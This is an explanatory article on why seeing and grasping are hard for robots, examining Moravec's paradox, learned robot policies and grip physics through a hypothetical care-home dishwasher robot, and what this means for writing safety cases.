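# Why Seeing and Grasping Are Harder for Robots Than They Look, and What That Means for Proving Robots Safe

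## What a robot must do to see and grasp, and what a safety case is

Robotic manipulation is the branch of robotics concerned with picking up, moving and using objects. It relies on robot perception, which turns data from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of what surrounds the robot and where each thing is. Factories have used robot arms since the second half of the twentieth century, mostly for repetitive jobs. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a gradual shift from such jobs towards homes, offices and shops, where nobody arranges the surroundings to suit the robot.

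People see and grasp with so little effort that they rarely think of either as a skill, but both are hard for robots. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for computers, and vice versa. Anyone who wants to run a robot near people has to show that it is safe enough. Several industries do this with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

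### A dishwasher in a care home

A hypothetical care home uses a wheeled robot with one arm to unload the dishwasher in its kitchen. Each load holds 40 items, including glasses and knives, and the kitchen runs two loads a day, so the robot makes 80 picks a day, or about 29,000 a year. Residents walk past while it works.

Companies are already pursuing the idea. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots to provide a cleaning service in cluttered homes. Figure AI has filmed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, which the company says it did without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the dishes were plastic and that the company gave no error rates.

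The care home's job looks easy. A person does it while talking to somebody else, the dishwasher stands in the same place every day, the crockery is familiar, and nobody is in a hurry. In the University of Cambridge's *Robots can go all the way to Mars*, roboticist Fumiya Iida observes that people can generally pick up an item without dropping or crushing it because they know by instinct how much force to use. All of this concerns apparent difficulty, which is how hard a task seems to people, judged by the effort it takes them. Actual difficulty is what it takes for a robot to do the task at a stated reliability over a stated range of conditions.

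### One pick, from image to check

Suppose the robot has to take a drinking glass out of the top rack. A camera records colour and distance, and software turns the distances into a point cloud, a set of points in space that each lie on a visible surface. The cloud is missing the far side of the glass and anything that a neighbouring bowl hides.

Software then has to estimate what the object is and where it is. It picks out the points that belong to the glass and computes the glass's pose, which takes three numbers for its position and three for the way it is turned. *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping* (2026) uses a physics simulator to test how errors in pose and shape affect the grasp, and reports that errors considered negligible by the standard measures can determine whether the grasp works.

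A program called a grasp planner chooses the grip. Most of the planners listed in *Towards Developing Standards and Guidelines for Robot Grasping and Manipulation Pipelines* (2025) take in a point cloud or a depth image and output a pose for the gripper, again as six numbers. A planner usually proposes many grips, so they have to be narrowed down to one. The method in *Single-View Shape Completion for Robotic Grasping in Clutter* (2025) first fills in the hidden side of the object, then gives every candidate grip a predicted score. It favours grips from roughly above, inside a 40-degree cone around the vertical, since these are less likely to hit a neighbouring object or the surface underneath. It keeps the best five and passes them one at a time to the motion planner, the program that looks for a path the arm can follow. The robot uses the first grip with a workable path, which may not be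 the one with the highest score, because the arm may be unable to reach that one.

*A Real-World Grasping-in-Clutter Performance Evaluation Benchmark for Robotic Food Waste Sorting* (2026) breaks the arm's movement into a series of poses. The arm leaves its home pose for a pre-grasp pose, moves in to the grasp pose, withdraws to a post-grasp pose and ends at a release pose, where the gripper opens. The motion planner has to keep the arm clear of any obstacles that appear in the robot's picture of the scene.

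At contact, the robot closes its fingers on the glass, which is the first physical test of what it predicted from an image. The glass slips if the fingers press too lightly and breaks if they press too hard. During the lift, the fingers bear the full weight of the glass, and a grip that held at rest may fail.

Finally, the robot checks that the glass is in the gripper and, later, that it stands on the shelf. It can do this with a new image, a force reading or the width at which the fingers stopped. Google DeepMind uses a separate model for this. According to the company's own announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), this model observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress until the task is done, so that the robot can correct itself if a step fails.

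Robotics textbooks draw this sequence as a loop. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls it "see, think, act". Each action changes what the sensors pick up next, and the new readings correct the plan. The book also warns that real systems rarely run as a single cycle. In its example of a small drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the map updates about twice a second, and the flight controller runs about 200 times a second.

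Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, distinguish closed-loop control, in which the robot looks again at every step and corrects its course, from open-loop control, in which it carries out a plan without looking. If the kitchen robot takes one picture and then reaches, and a cup tips over and moves the glass in the meantime, the gripper arrives where the glass used to be.

### Programmed arms and learned policies

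A traditional industrial arm needs very little of this. An engineer stores a motion, a fixture holds each part at the programmed position, and the arm repeats the motion for years. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a welding robot, which uses feedback to stay precise. Engineers design the robot and the factory around it together to prevent unexpected events, and human supervisors step in if one happens anyway. Parada wrote in July 2026 that most robots still follow a program, or a human operator, through narrow and repetitive sequences.

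A care home kitchen has no fixtures to hold objects in known positions. One way to deal with this is the chain of steps above, in which engineers build separate modules for perception, planning and control, and join them up. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source software library, treats this as the classical approach and contrasts it with robot learning, where a single program turns what the robot senses directly into its next movements. Such a program, trained on data, is a learned policy.

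The two designs differ in what an engineer can inspect. The modular chain produces a number for the position of the glass, so an engineer can check it and find that it is two centimetres out. A learned policy may contain no such number. Agia points out that this opacity makes it hard to tell why a policy succeeded or failed, and whether it is operating in conditions where it had enough training to be reliable. Some recent designs reduce the problem by producing a readable intermediate result, such as a subtask in words or a path for the gripper, before they generate movements.

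Training usually starts with demonstrations. A person operates the robot from a distance, a practice known as teleoperation, and a computer records what the sensors registered and what commands the person gave. The simplest way to learn from these recordings is behaviour cloning. Write x for a recorded situation, u for the command the person gave in it, and π for the policy, so that π(x) is the command the policy would give. Training adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make the average gap small over all N recorded pairs, for instance

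(1/N) Σ (π(xᵢ) − uᵢ)²

This quantity measures how closely the robot matches the demonstrator. It reflects whether the glass reached the shelf unbroken only to the extent that the demonstrator was good at the job.

Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness, which Gammelli and colleagues call covariate shift. When the policy makes a small error, the gripper ends up slightly away from any position in the demonstrations, so the next command is a little worse. The errors build up until the robot is in a situation its training never covered. In DAgger, a standard remedy, the robot runs under its own policy, and an expert then gives the right command for each situation it reached. These answers are added to the data, and the policy is trained again. Repeating this several times brings the training data closer to what the robot encounters, but each round needs more answers from the expert.

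The amount of training data varies widely between methods. According to Kadam and Parsa, the ACT method learned fine two-armed skills from 50 demonstrations, Google's RT-1 used about 130,000 recorded attempts from 13 robots, and the π0 model used about 10,000 hours of data from teleoperated robots.

### What a vision-language-action model adds

A policy trained only on dishwasher demonstrations cannot connect the words "the blue mug" with anything in the rack. A vision-language model can, because its developers trained it on images and text from the web, and it can also answer questions about a picture. A vision-language-action model starts from such a model and adds training on robot data, so that it takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) restrict the term to systems that generate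 the control commands themselves, which excludes those that only select from ready-made skills. Google DeepMind introduced the name in 2023 with RT-2, which wrote robot actions as text tokens, the units a language model uses to write words.

These models are large, and many can run only a few times a second, while a robot needs commands tens or hundreds of times a second. The usual solution is the action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the model produces in one pass. The robot carries out all or part of a chunk before starting the next, so for a fraction of a second it acts on an outdated image. Kadam and Parsa add that most of these models take in only the current moment. If a plate slides in front of a knife, such a model keeps no record that the knife is there.

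How much the web knowledge helps with handling is less clear than the name suggests. Kadam and Parsa cite tests on π0.5, a successor to π0, in which its developers left out one source of training data at a time. Data from other robots and other places mattered in homes new to the robot. Web data helped mainly with objects absent from the robot data, and its effect on overall task success was not statistically significant. In the care home, web training would then help the robot find an unfamiliar gravy boat but perhaps do little to help it get the gravy boat out of the rack.

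The newest models control more of the robot's body. Parada says that Gemini Robotics 2 can make a humanoid walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf, and that a smaller version typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed robot.

### Terms for reliability and for danger

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task under the test conditions. If the kitchen robot puts away 38 of 40 items, its success rate for that load is 95%. The rate depends on what counts as the task. If the robot grasps a glass properly but sets it down on the edge of the shelf, it has succeeded at grasping the glass but failed at putting it away.

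Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. It can happen when the care home buys new tumblers or somebody replaces the kitchen lamp. Covariate shift is distribution shift that the robot causes through its own errors. Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change that a person would hardly notice. According to Agia, current vision-language-action models are highly sensitive to changes in, among other things, an object's shape, position and look, the lighting, and the phrasing of the instruction.

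The operating conditions are the stated objects, places, people and circumstances for which a robot is claimed to be safe. Self-driving car engineers call these the "operational design domain". For the care home, the stated conditions would have to include the kitchen, the crockery, the lighting, the hours of work and who may be in the room.

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a moving arm, a falling robot or a knife in a gripper. A knife is a hazard even when the robot holds it exactly as intended, while some failures, such as dropping a plastic beaker, pose little danger. A safety function is a part of the machine meant to prevent harm, for example by stopping the robot when a person comes near. Parada calls such a stop a key requirement in the safety standards for robots that work alongside people, and reports that Google DeepMind's reasoning model can trigger one.

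### The safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It gives the standard definition, which requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for the care home's kitchen therefore does not apply to a nursery, or even to the same kitchen with a different dishwasher, unless somebody argues that it does.

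*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contrasts safety cases with an older method, in which a developer showed that it had followed a set of rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that rules did not encourage developers to assess their systems' safety comprehensively. In a safety case, the developer must instead argue that the risk is acceptable and state the scope within which the argument holds.

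One common way to set out a case uses claims, arguments and evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes the parts: a claim is a statement put forward for acceptance, the evidence supports it, and the argument explains why the evidence is enough. For one danger in the invented kitchen, the structure could look like this:

- Claim: the risk that the moving arm injures a passing resident is acceptably low.
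- Argument: the arm stops before anyone comes within its reach, and an arm that has stopped cannot strike a person.
- Evidence: records of stopping tests in this kitchen, with people approaching from every direction in which residents walk.

A full case contains many such triples, because a broad claim such as "the robot is safe in this kitchen" is too general for any single test to support. The writers break it down into smaller claims, about the arm, the knives, broken glass and the wheeled base, until each is specific enough to check against evidence. They also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. A defeater for the stopping tests might be that every participant walked upright, but two of the residents use wheelchairs.

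## Is what is easy for people hard for robots?

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers do as well as adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old child. His paradox is narrower than the popular version, which covers tasks of every kind. Moravec compared formal puzzles with seeing and moving, and he was writing about the computers of his day.

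In *The Universal Robot*, a paper from soon after the book, Moravec recalls how the contrast appeared. By 1965, computers could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. By the time he wrote the paper, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but roboticists could have offered only "a complex and unreliable machine" for moving the pieces.

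Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had the same experience in the late 1960s, when he and Seymour Papert set out to make a robot at MIT that could build with blocks. His 1986 book *The Society of Mind* describes the work in a section called *Easy Things Are Hard*. The robot needed hundreds of small programs, including some that used touch to confirm what the camera appeared to show. Even the rule that a builder should not take blocks out of the tower he is building turned out to be complicated. Minsky argues that nobody had expected this because "we're least aware of what our minds do best". He adds elsewhere that people therefore cannot trust their offhand judgments about which of their own activities are simple.

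The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a related point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." People recognise a face or ride a bicycle without being able to state the rules they follow, and Polanyi called this knowledge tacit. In 2014 the economist David Autor named the idea Polanyi's paradox and applied it to automation. Programmers cannot write down a procedure that nobody can describe. Training a robot on demonstrations avoids part of this problem, because a learned policy does not need the rules in words. But tacit knowledge also affects whoever writes down the operating conditions. A care home manager might list the crockery and the lighting and not think to mention that the glasses are wet.

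### The evolutionary argument

Moravec explained the contrast by evolution. With Minsky's point about awareness added, the argument runs as follows:

1. Seeing and moving are old skills. Animals have depended on them for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to optimise them.
2. Highly optimised skills run without conscious attention.
3. People judge difficulty by the effort they notice, so these skills seem easy.
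4. A skill that depends on a lot of optimised machinery is hard to reproduce in a computer.
5. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are not very good at it, so it feels hard, but a computer needs comparatively little to match them.

If all five hold, skills that seem effortless will tend to be hard to engineer, and some skills that feel difficult will be easy.

Everyday tasks can involve many skills that people use without conscious attention. For *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020), the roboticist Eric Jang filmed himself opening a package of dates. In the 36-second video, he counted about 14 motor and cognitive skills, such as adjusting his grip when the package slipped. He had noticed none of them until he went through the video frame by frame. Jang sees no paradox here, since the physical world is so complicated that people could not have survived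 if they had to think about every movement.

The premise about age needs qualifying. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, supports the paradox but considers Moravec's explanation inadequate. He points out that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that a skill's age matters only if getting better at it also helped animals survive and reproduce. Sight and movement are old skills that met this condition, but communication did not, because communicating well is of little use to an animal whose fellows do it badly.

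Erdil also argues that the human genome is much too small to store finished skills. By his estimate, it holds about 400 megabytes of information, while recording the connections in a brain would take about 100 terabytes. In his view, evolution has optimised the brain's design and the way it learns, but each child still has to learn to grasp.

Erdil gives a different reason why old skills seem easy. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. A brilliant mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one, but almost everybody can pick up a cup, so mathematics looks hard and picking up a cup looks easy. This explanation has the advantage that researchers could measure the gap.

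The step from "optimised" to "hard to reproduce" is the weakest. Moravec thought that computing power was a large part of the problem. He estimated that computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement. He expected the first general-purpose robots, able to handle most objects, between about 2000 and 2010, running on about a billion operations per second. Erdil compares the raw processing power of a whole brain to that of a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Since the computing power now exists and robots still can't handle most things in most places, what they lack is not mainly arithmetic speed.

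### Narayanan's objections

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan attacked the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. His main complaint is that nobody has ever tested it. A test would take a sample of tasks, find out how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plot the two against each other. AI researchers who say the paradox holds have in effect sampled only the tasks that interest their field. Narayanan's examples fall into four groups:

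| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Telling how bright an image is; playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs or stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts; NP-complete problems |

(For NP-complete problems, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the exact answer, and there are strong mathematical reasons to think that none exists.)

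Programmers deal with tasks like measuring brightness every day, and nobody finds them remarkable. Tasks like predicting hit songs get little serious attention because there is almost no progress to report. Soccer attracts researchers because people can do it and robots so far cannot, while companies invest in web search because it is useful. Anyone who looks only at examples like soccer and web search will find a strong negative correlation between how easy a task is for people and how easy it is for machines, whatever the rest of the table contains.

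The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* had already attributed the popular version of the paradox to the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Surprising examples come to mind more easily.

Narayanan also disputes that reasoning is easy for computers. Moravec's evidence included 1970s programs such as STRIPS, which solved problems like stacking blocks in a given order. Narayanan replies that such programs work only in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are completely specified. Open-ended reasoning requires common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves consider hard for AI. He suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the underlying knowledge. He also offers a non-biological explanation for why chess is easier for AI than legal reasoning.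 A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments for an AI system to learn from.

His historical counterexample is computer vision, which people used to cite in support of the paradox. Around 2012, computers became dramatically better at recognising objects in images once researchers trained deep neural networks on graphics processors. Most of the scientific ideas they used dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. Seeing was just as easy for people before the improvement as after it, so nobody could have used that ease to predict when the improvement would come.

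The objection that matters most for safety is Narayanan's argument that believing robotics is hard by nature gives false comfort. People who believe it conclude that they need not worry yet about robots' dangers or effects on jobs, but he warns that a breakthrough in robotics could come tomorrow. (He grants that one in reasoning could too.) He would rather institutions adapt to technology that is clearly coming than try to predict capabilities, and he thinks they usually have time because new technology spreads slowly. Waymo, for example, began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Slow adoption may give an economy time to adapt, but it is less reassuring for the first care home to buy a robot, which has to deal with the technology as soon as the robot arrives.

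### Replies to the objections

Erdil published his defence more than a year before Narayanan's essay, but it is relevant to the charge that the paradox predicts nothing. He proposed the rule that the larger the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training, the earlier AI should automate the task, with more weight on tasks that have plentiful data. From this he forecast that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and much of senior management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He calls the picture speculative and the rule one signal among many.

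Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned this reasoning into scores for about 19,000 work tasks in a US government database. The scores combine variation in human performance, tacit knowledge, the amount of data, and how far the brain's methods are ahead of AI's. By these scores, management and science are the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction the least. The paradox can therefore be used to make predictions, but the evidence for them is limited. AI models assigned the scores, and the correlation of 0.72 that Schaal reports is with an earlier index that also relied on AI ratings, so it doesn't show whether the predictions match what machines went on to do.

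A commenter replying to the forum post argues that the original paradox still holds, because deep learning had not closed the gap between computer vision and a person's instant understanding of a scene, though the gap seemed to be narrowing.

Defenders could make two further arguments. One is that Moravec never said the difficulty was permanent. *The Universal Robot* forecasts that machines will eventually match human perception and movement, so progress in vision does not refute him. That progress also came decades after good checkers programs, as he would have expected. This argument supports Moravec's own claim but not the popular version of it, which people use to predict what will stay hard.

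The other concerns the sampling problem. Selective memory can explain why people remember only the mismatches, but not why so many of them follow the same pattern, with calculation and board games easy for computers and perception and movement hard. That pattern must have another cause, possibly evolution.

Another possible explanation is a lack of data, which Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg points to in A3's *Marketing's Paradox*, an article from a robotics trade association. He puts the data behind large language models at "100,000 years' worth" and says that nothing close to it exists for robots. People have written down a great deal of their reasoning but recorded almost nothing of what their hands do. Evolution may explain that too, since people rarely bother to write down what everyone can do. Unlike a skill's evolutionary age, though, a lack of data is a problem companies can spend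 money on.

### A strong claim and a weak claim

Much of this dispute comes from treating two claims as one. The strong claim is that the easier a task is for people, the harder it should be for a machine. The weak claim is that a task being easy for people is no evidence that it is easy for a machine. Someone who accepts only the weak claim would not use how easy people find a task to predict how hard a machine will find it. The forum post takes roughly this position, describing the two kinds of difficulty as "just not particularly aligned at all" rather than as opposites.

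The usual examples look different under each claim:

| Task | For people | For machines | Strong claim | Weak claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing chess moves | Hard | Grandmaster level by about 1990 | Fits | Does not apply |
| Moving the chess pieces | Easy | Unreliable in about 1990 | Fits | Fits |
| Tic-tac-toe | Easy | Easy | Wrong | Compatible |
| Labelling images | Easy | Hard until about 2012, then much easier | Right, then wrong | Compatible |
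| Walking | Easy | Hard in 1988, very good now | Right, then increasingly wrong | Compatible |
| Folding laundry | Easy | Some success with towels | Too coarse to help | Compatible |

Chess is the best example for the strong claim that what is easy for people is hard for robots, and the reverse. Choosing good moves is hard for people but easy for a computer, while seeing and picking up the pieces is easy for people but hard for a robot. Tic-tac-toe is a counterexample because choosing good moves is easy for both, and there are thousands of others like it.

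Image labelling and walking show that the answer changes over time. Goldberg describes the mobility of today's humanoids as "really, really good", while their dexterity is far behind. (Rodney Brooks, who made observations similar to Moravec's in the 1980s, also doubts that today's humanoids will learn dexterity, largely because of touch.) Walking and using one's hands are both ancient skills that people perform without thinking. If ease for people were a good predictor of ease for robots, robots should be roughly as good at one as at the other.

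In laundry, for example, a person would not find buttoning a shirt much harder than folding a towel. Goldberg says companies can now show a robot folding towels, but he does not expect to see one button a shirt for a long time.

No example in the table contradicts the weak claim, but that is partly because the claim rules out so little. It would be hard to defend if tasks that people find easy were generally easy for machines too. Six examples chosen for being well known cannot rule that out, and choosing them that way is exactly the kind of selection Narayanan complains about.

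### Attempts to measure it

Since Narayanan's essay, at least one study has come close to drawing the plot he asked for. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) mainly studied which of several correct answers people and AI models choose. They also compared how difficult 100 puzzles, 20 from each of five families, were for people and for three AI models. They measured difficulty for people by the median time to a correct answer, and for the models by the median amount of reasoning text generated before a valid answer.

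Within each family of puzzles, the ones that were harder for people were mostly harder for the models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, the correlation was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Most of the reversal comes from two families. Arithmetic puzzles, in which the solver must make 24 from four numbers, were the hardest for people and the easiest for every model. Mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people.

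Another commenter under the forum post had guessed at this sort of pattern. He suggested that there are many separate scales of difficulty and that people cover only a narrow band of each. Within one scale, tasks that are harder for people may also be harder for computers, but the overall difficulty of each scale is very different for the two.

These results support both claims a little. The strong claim predicts the negative pooled correlation, and mazes are at least a spatial task. But that correlation depends on which five families the researchers included, and a sixth could shift it. The positive correlations within families count against the strictest form of the weak claim, because there, how easy a puzzle is for people does carry some information about how easy it is for models. Neither result involved a robot. Both come from small puzzles that people and models can solve reliably,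 and response time and reasoning text are different measures.

Two other studies can be used to compare what people find easy with how well AI models perform on less artificial tasks. *CogToM* (2026) tests whether language models can work out what people believe and want. On most of its tasks, model accuracy was close to the rate at which two human experts agreed on the answers. On some, the experts agreed every time but the models scored below 30%. The test involved no camera or gripper, so tasks that are easy for people can be hard for AI even when no robot body is involved.

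*OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) tested AI agents on 108 office and professional jobs done on a computer, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent tested completed 20.6% of them. Completion fell towards zero on the longest jobs, which counts against the strong claim because those jobs were difficult for people too. But jobs that people found easy were often still hard for the agents, which is consistent with the weak claim.

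### Mathematics and robot handling in 2026

The contrast Moravec described is now more extreme than he could have shown in 1988. Wang and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that recent AI breakthroughs on long-standing open problems in mathematics indicate that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled human researchers. Nearly everyone can find a cup behind a cereal box, but in October *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reported that current robot policies can often carry out single motions once the scene is easy, but do not yet reliably reason through the conditions that make real handling hard, such as clutter and partly hidden objects.

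Erdil deserves some credit for forecasting this order in December 2024. This order also weakens, at least for mathematics, Narayanan's January 2026 remark that AI reasoning able to replace human expertise in scientific research was still very much unsolved.

But this is only one pair of tasks, and people noticed it because the contrast is so striking. A comparison with long office jobs would have been less striking and pointed the other way. Mathematics and robot handling also differ in much more than how easy people find them. Mathematical arguments are text, with plenty of examples to learn from, and a computer can check a fully formal proof automatically. A robot has to learn from scarce recordings, and each attempt takes real time and may break something. Narayanan's point about quick feedback and Goldberg's about data would have led to the same forecast as the evolutionary explanation,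 so the forecast's success doesn't show which explanation is right.

The robot half of the contrast also fits the strong claim less neatly than it seems to. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* describes robots having less trouble moving the arm than working out which object the instruction means and what is still there once something hides it. The paper treats handling as "a reasoning problem before it is a control problem". If that is right, a single pick involves both sides of Moravec's division between reasoning, which is easy for machines, and acting, which is hard.

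### Why a safety case needs only the weak claim

Suppose the manager of the care home says the robot will be reliable because unloading a dishwasher is simple. In a safety case, the claim would be that the robot seldom drops a glass, the argument would be that the task is easy, and the evidence would be that the staff do it every day while chatting. The weak claim is a defeater for this argument, because the ease with which the staff do the task is evidence about the staff, not the robot. Once an assessor points this out, the claim has no support, and somebody has to supply test results from the robot itself.

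The assessor only has to show that people finding a job easy does not prove the robot can do it well. They do not have to show that the robot is bad at the job, or settle whether Moravec was right about evolution or what a complete plot of all tasks would look like.

If correlations like those within puzzle families also held for crockery, the staff's sense that a wine glass is trickier than a mug might help the manager choose what to test next, once tests had shown how the robot does with mugs. But the manager could not use it to work out how often the robot drops either one.

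Even if the strong claim were true, it would not give us a failure rate. At 29,000 picks a year, a robot that succeeds 99% of the time fails about 290 times, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails about 29 times. A roboticist could reasonably call the task hard in both cases, but the care home would have ten times as many failures to deal with from the first robot.

Relying on the strong claim can also make a safety case worse. It suggests that tasks people find difficult need less testing because machines are supposed to be good at them. It also encourages arguments from incapability. For example, a developer might leave kitchen knives out of the analysis because the robot cannot pick up anything so thin and flat. Even if that is true at the time of the assessment, a software update could change it, and nobody would have examined what the robot does with a knife in its gripper.

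## Why grasping and handling objects is hard

The care home's robot has a two-fingered gripper, which holds a glass by friction. Whether the robot drops the glass depends largely on how slippery the glass is, and that is hard to judge from camera images.

### Squeezing a wet glass

Suppose two fingers press on a glass from opposite sides, each with a force N. Friction at each finger can carry a load of up to μN, where μ, the coefficient of friction, is a number that depends on the two surfaces. A glass of mass m weighs mg, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The fingers can hold it up only if 2μN is at least mg, which gives

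N ≥ mg/(2μ)

If μ is 0.5 for a dry 0.3 kg glass, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons to hold it. (One newton is about the weight of a small apple.) If water lowers μ to 0.15, the minimum rises to 9.8 newtons, although the glass weighs the same and looks much the same.

This is the force for a glass at rest. When the arm accelerates upward, the fingers also have to accelerate the glass, so g becomes g + a, where a is the upward acceleration. A grip just strong enough to hold a still glass will let it slip at the start of the lift.

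The shape of the glass matters too. Most tumblers are wider at the rim, and they stand upside down in a dishwasher. When the fingers squeeze one from the sides, the sloping wall turns part of the squeeze into a downward push, much as a wet bar of soap shoots out of a fist. If the wall slopes by an angle θ from the vertical, the minimum becomes

N ≥ mg / (2 tan(arctan μ − θ))

For the same 0.3 kg glass, the minimum force per finger is:

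| | Dry (μ = 0.5) | Wet (μ = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight sides, at rest | 2.9 N | 9.8 N |
| Straight sides, accelerating upwards at 2 m/s² | 3.5 N | 11.8 N |
| Upside down, sides sloping by 5°, at rest | 3.7 N | 23.9 N |

Once the slope reaches arctan μ, which is about 8.5° for the wet glass, it slips out however hard the fingers press.

Roboticists describe this limit with a friction cone, the set of directions in which a finger can push on a surface without sliding. The cone is narrower for a wet glass than for a dry one. Two opposing fingers have force closure on an object if the line between them lies inside both cones and their pads are soft enough to resist twisting. This means the grip can resist a push or a twist from any direction. Two hard fingertips that each touch at a single point don't provide force closure, because the object can rotate around the line between them. A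 robot that picks up a heavy mug by one edge may support its weight but still let it tip and spill.

Force closure assumes that the fingers can press as hard as they need to, but real glasses can break. If a thin tumbler cracked at 20 newtons, the robot would have a comfortable range of forces for most of the cases in the table, but no force would work for the wet glass with sloping sides. The robot would have to grip that glass differently, or someone would have to dry it first.

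### How a few millimetres become a collision

A robot has to get its fingers on either side of a glass before it can grip with the right force. In the interview *Ken Goldberg on why your robot butler isn't here yet*, Goldberg names three kinds of error that robots have to compensate for: perception, control and physics. A perception error is a wrong estimate of where the object is. A control error is a difference between where the software sends the gripper and where the gripper ends up. Popular Science's *Why advanced robots still struggle with simple tasks* (2024), which covers a talk by Goldberg, describes cameras and arms getting out of sync, so that the robot suddenly drops things. A physics error is a wrong prediction of how the object will move when something touches it.

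These errors can add up. Suppose the gripper opens to 90 mm and the glass is 70 mm across, which leaves 10 mm on each side. The camera software places the glass 6 mm too far to the left, and the arm stops another 5 mm to the left. The gripper is 11 mm off, so its right finger comes down on the glass. Either error alone would have been harmless. In Goldberg's example, the robot hits a delicate wine glass and probably breaks it.

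Ten millimetres is a tight allowance for current methods. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted in Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), guesses from videos that robots trained on demonstrations are precise to roughly 1 to 3 cm. That is good enough for folding towels but far too coarse for handling glasses in a full rack.

To illustrate physics errors, Goldberg suggests pushing a pencil across a table with one finger. The pencil moves forward briefly, then turns in a direction that depends on microscopic points of contact underneath it, which nobody can see. In his talk, a robot repeatedly pushed a bottle in the same way and with the same force, and the bottle ended up somewhere slightly different each time. Goldberg calls the problem unsolvable, whatever sensors or models people develop. That may be too strong a claim about physics, but it is a fair description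 of the problem for a kitchen robot, whose camera has no view of the underside of a glass.

With any position error, one of the robot's fingers nearly always touches the glass before the other and pushes it like this. People have the same problem and get around it with what Goldberg calls caging. They put their fingers around the object before closing them. The object can still move but cannot escape, so they don't need to predict where it will go.

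Caging needs room, though, and in a cluttered rack a bowl or a prong may be where a finger should go. The robot can reach in beside the glass with less clearance, push the bowl aside without knowing where it will stop, or remove the bowl first, which is another pick that could fail.

The robot also can't detect some contacts until it lifts the object. If a prong catches the rim of the glass, a force calculated from the glass's weight alone is too small, because the fingers must also overcome the pull of the prong. The glass then slips in the fingers, or comes free with a jerk and hits the object next to it.

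Soft objects add a different difficulty because they change shape as soon as the robot touches them. Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, but describing a dishcloth takes many more. Billard and Kragic (2019), in *Trends and challenges in robot manipulation*, report that robots handle flexible things such as fruit and clothing poorly, and that cutting, bending and inserting are particularly hard because the robot needs an accurate model of how the material will deform.

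Yet robots trained on demonstrations now handle towels fairly well. According to Holson, this is because folding a towel needs little force, the robot can see whether it has hold of the cloth, and a pinch anywhere near the corner will do. A towel tolerates a lot of error even though it is hard to model, while a wine glass, which is rigid and easy to model, tolerates almost none. An engineer can better decide which items in the care home's dishwasher need the most testing by considering how much error each one tolerates, as well as how complicated it is.

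### What people feel when they lift something

People deal with slippery objects mostly without noticing. Johansson and Westling (1984), in *Roles of glabrous skin receptors and sensorimotor memory in automatic control*, measured how they do it. (Glabrous skin is hairless skin, as on the palm and fingertips.) Nine volunteers in Umeå, Sweden, lifted a small object, usually weighing 400 g, between thumb and index finger. The experimenters switched the surfaces between sandpaper, suede and silk from one lift to the next, in light too dim for the volunteers to tell them apart. To find the weakest grip that would hold, they asked the volunteers to part their fingers slowly until the object fell. The ratio of grip force to load at that moment is 1/(2μ), as for the robot's two fingers.

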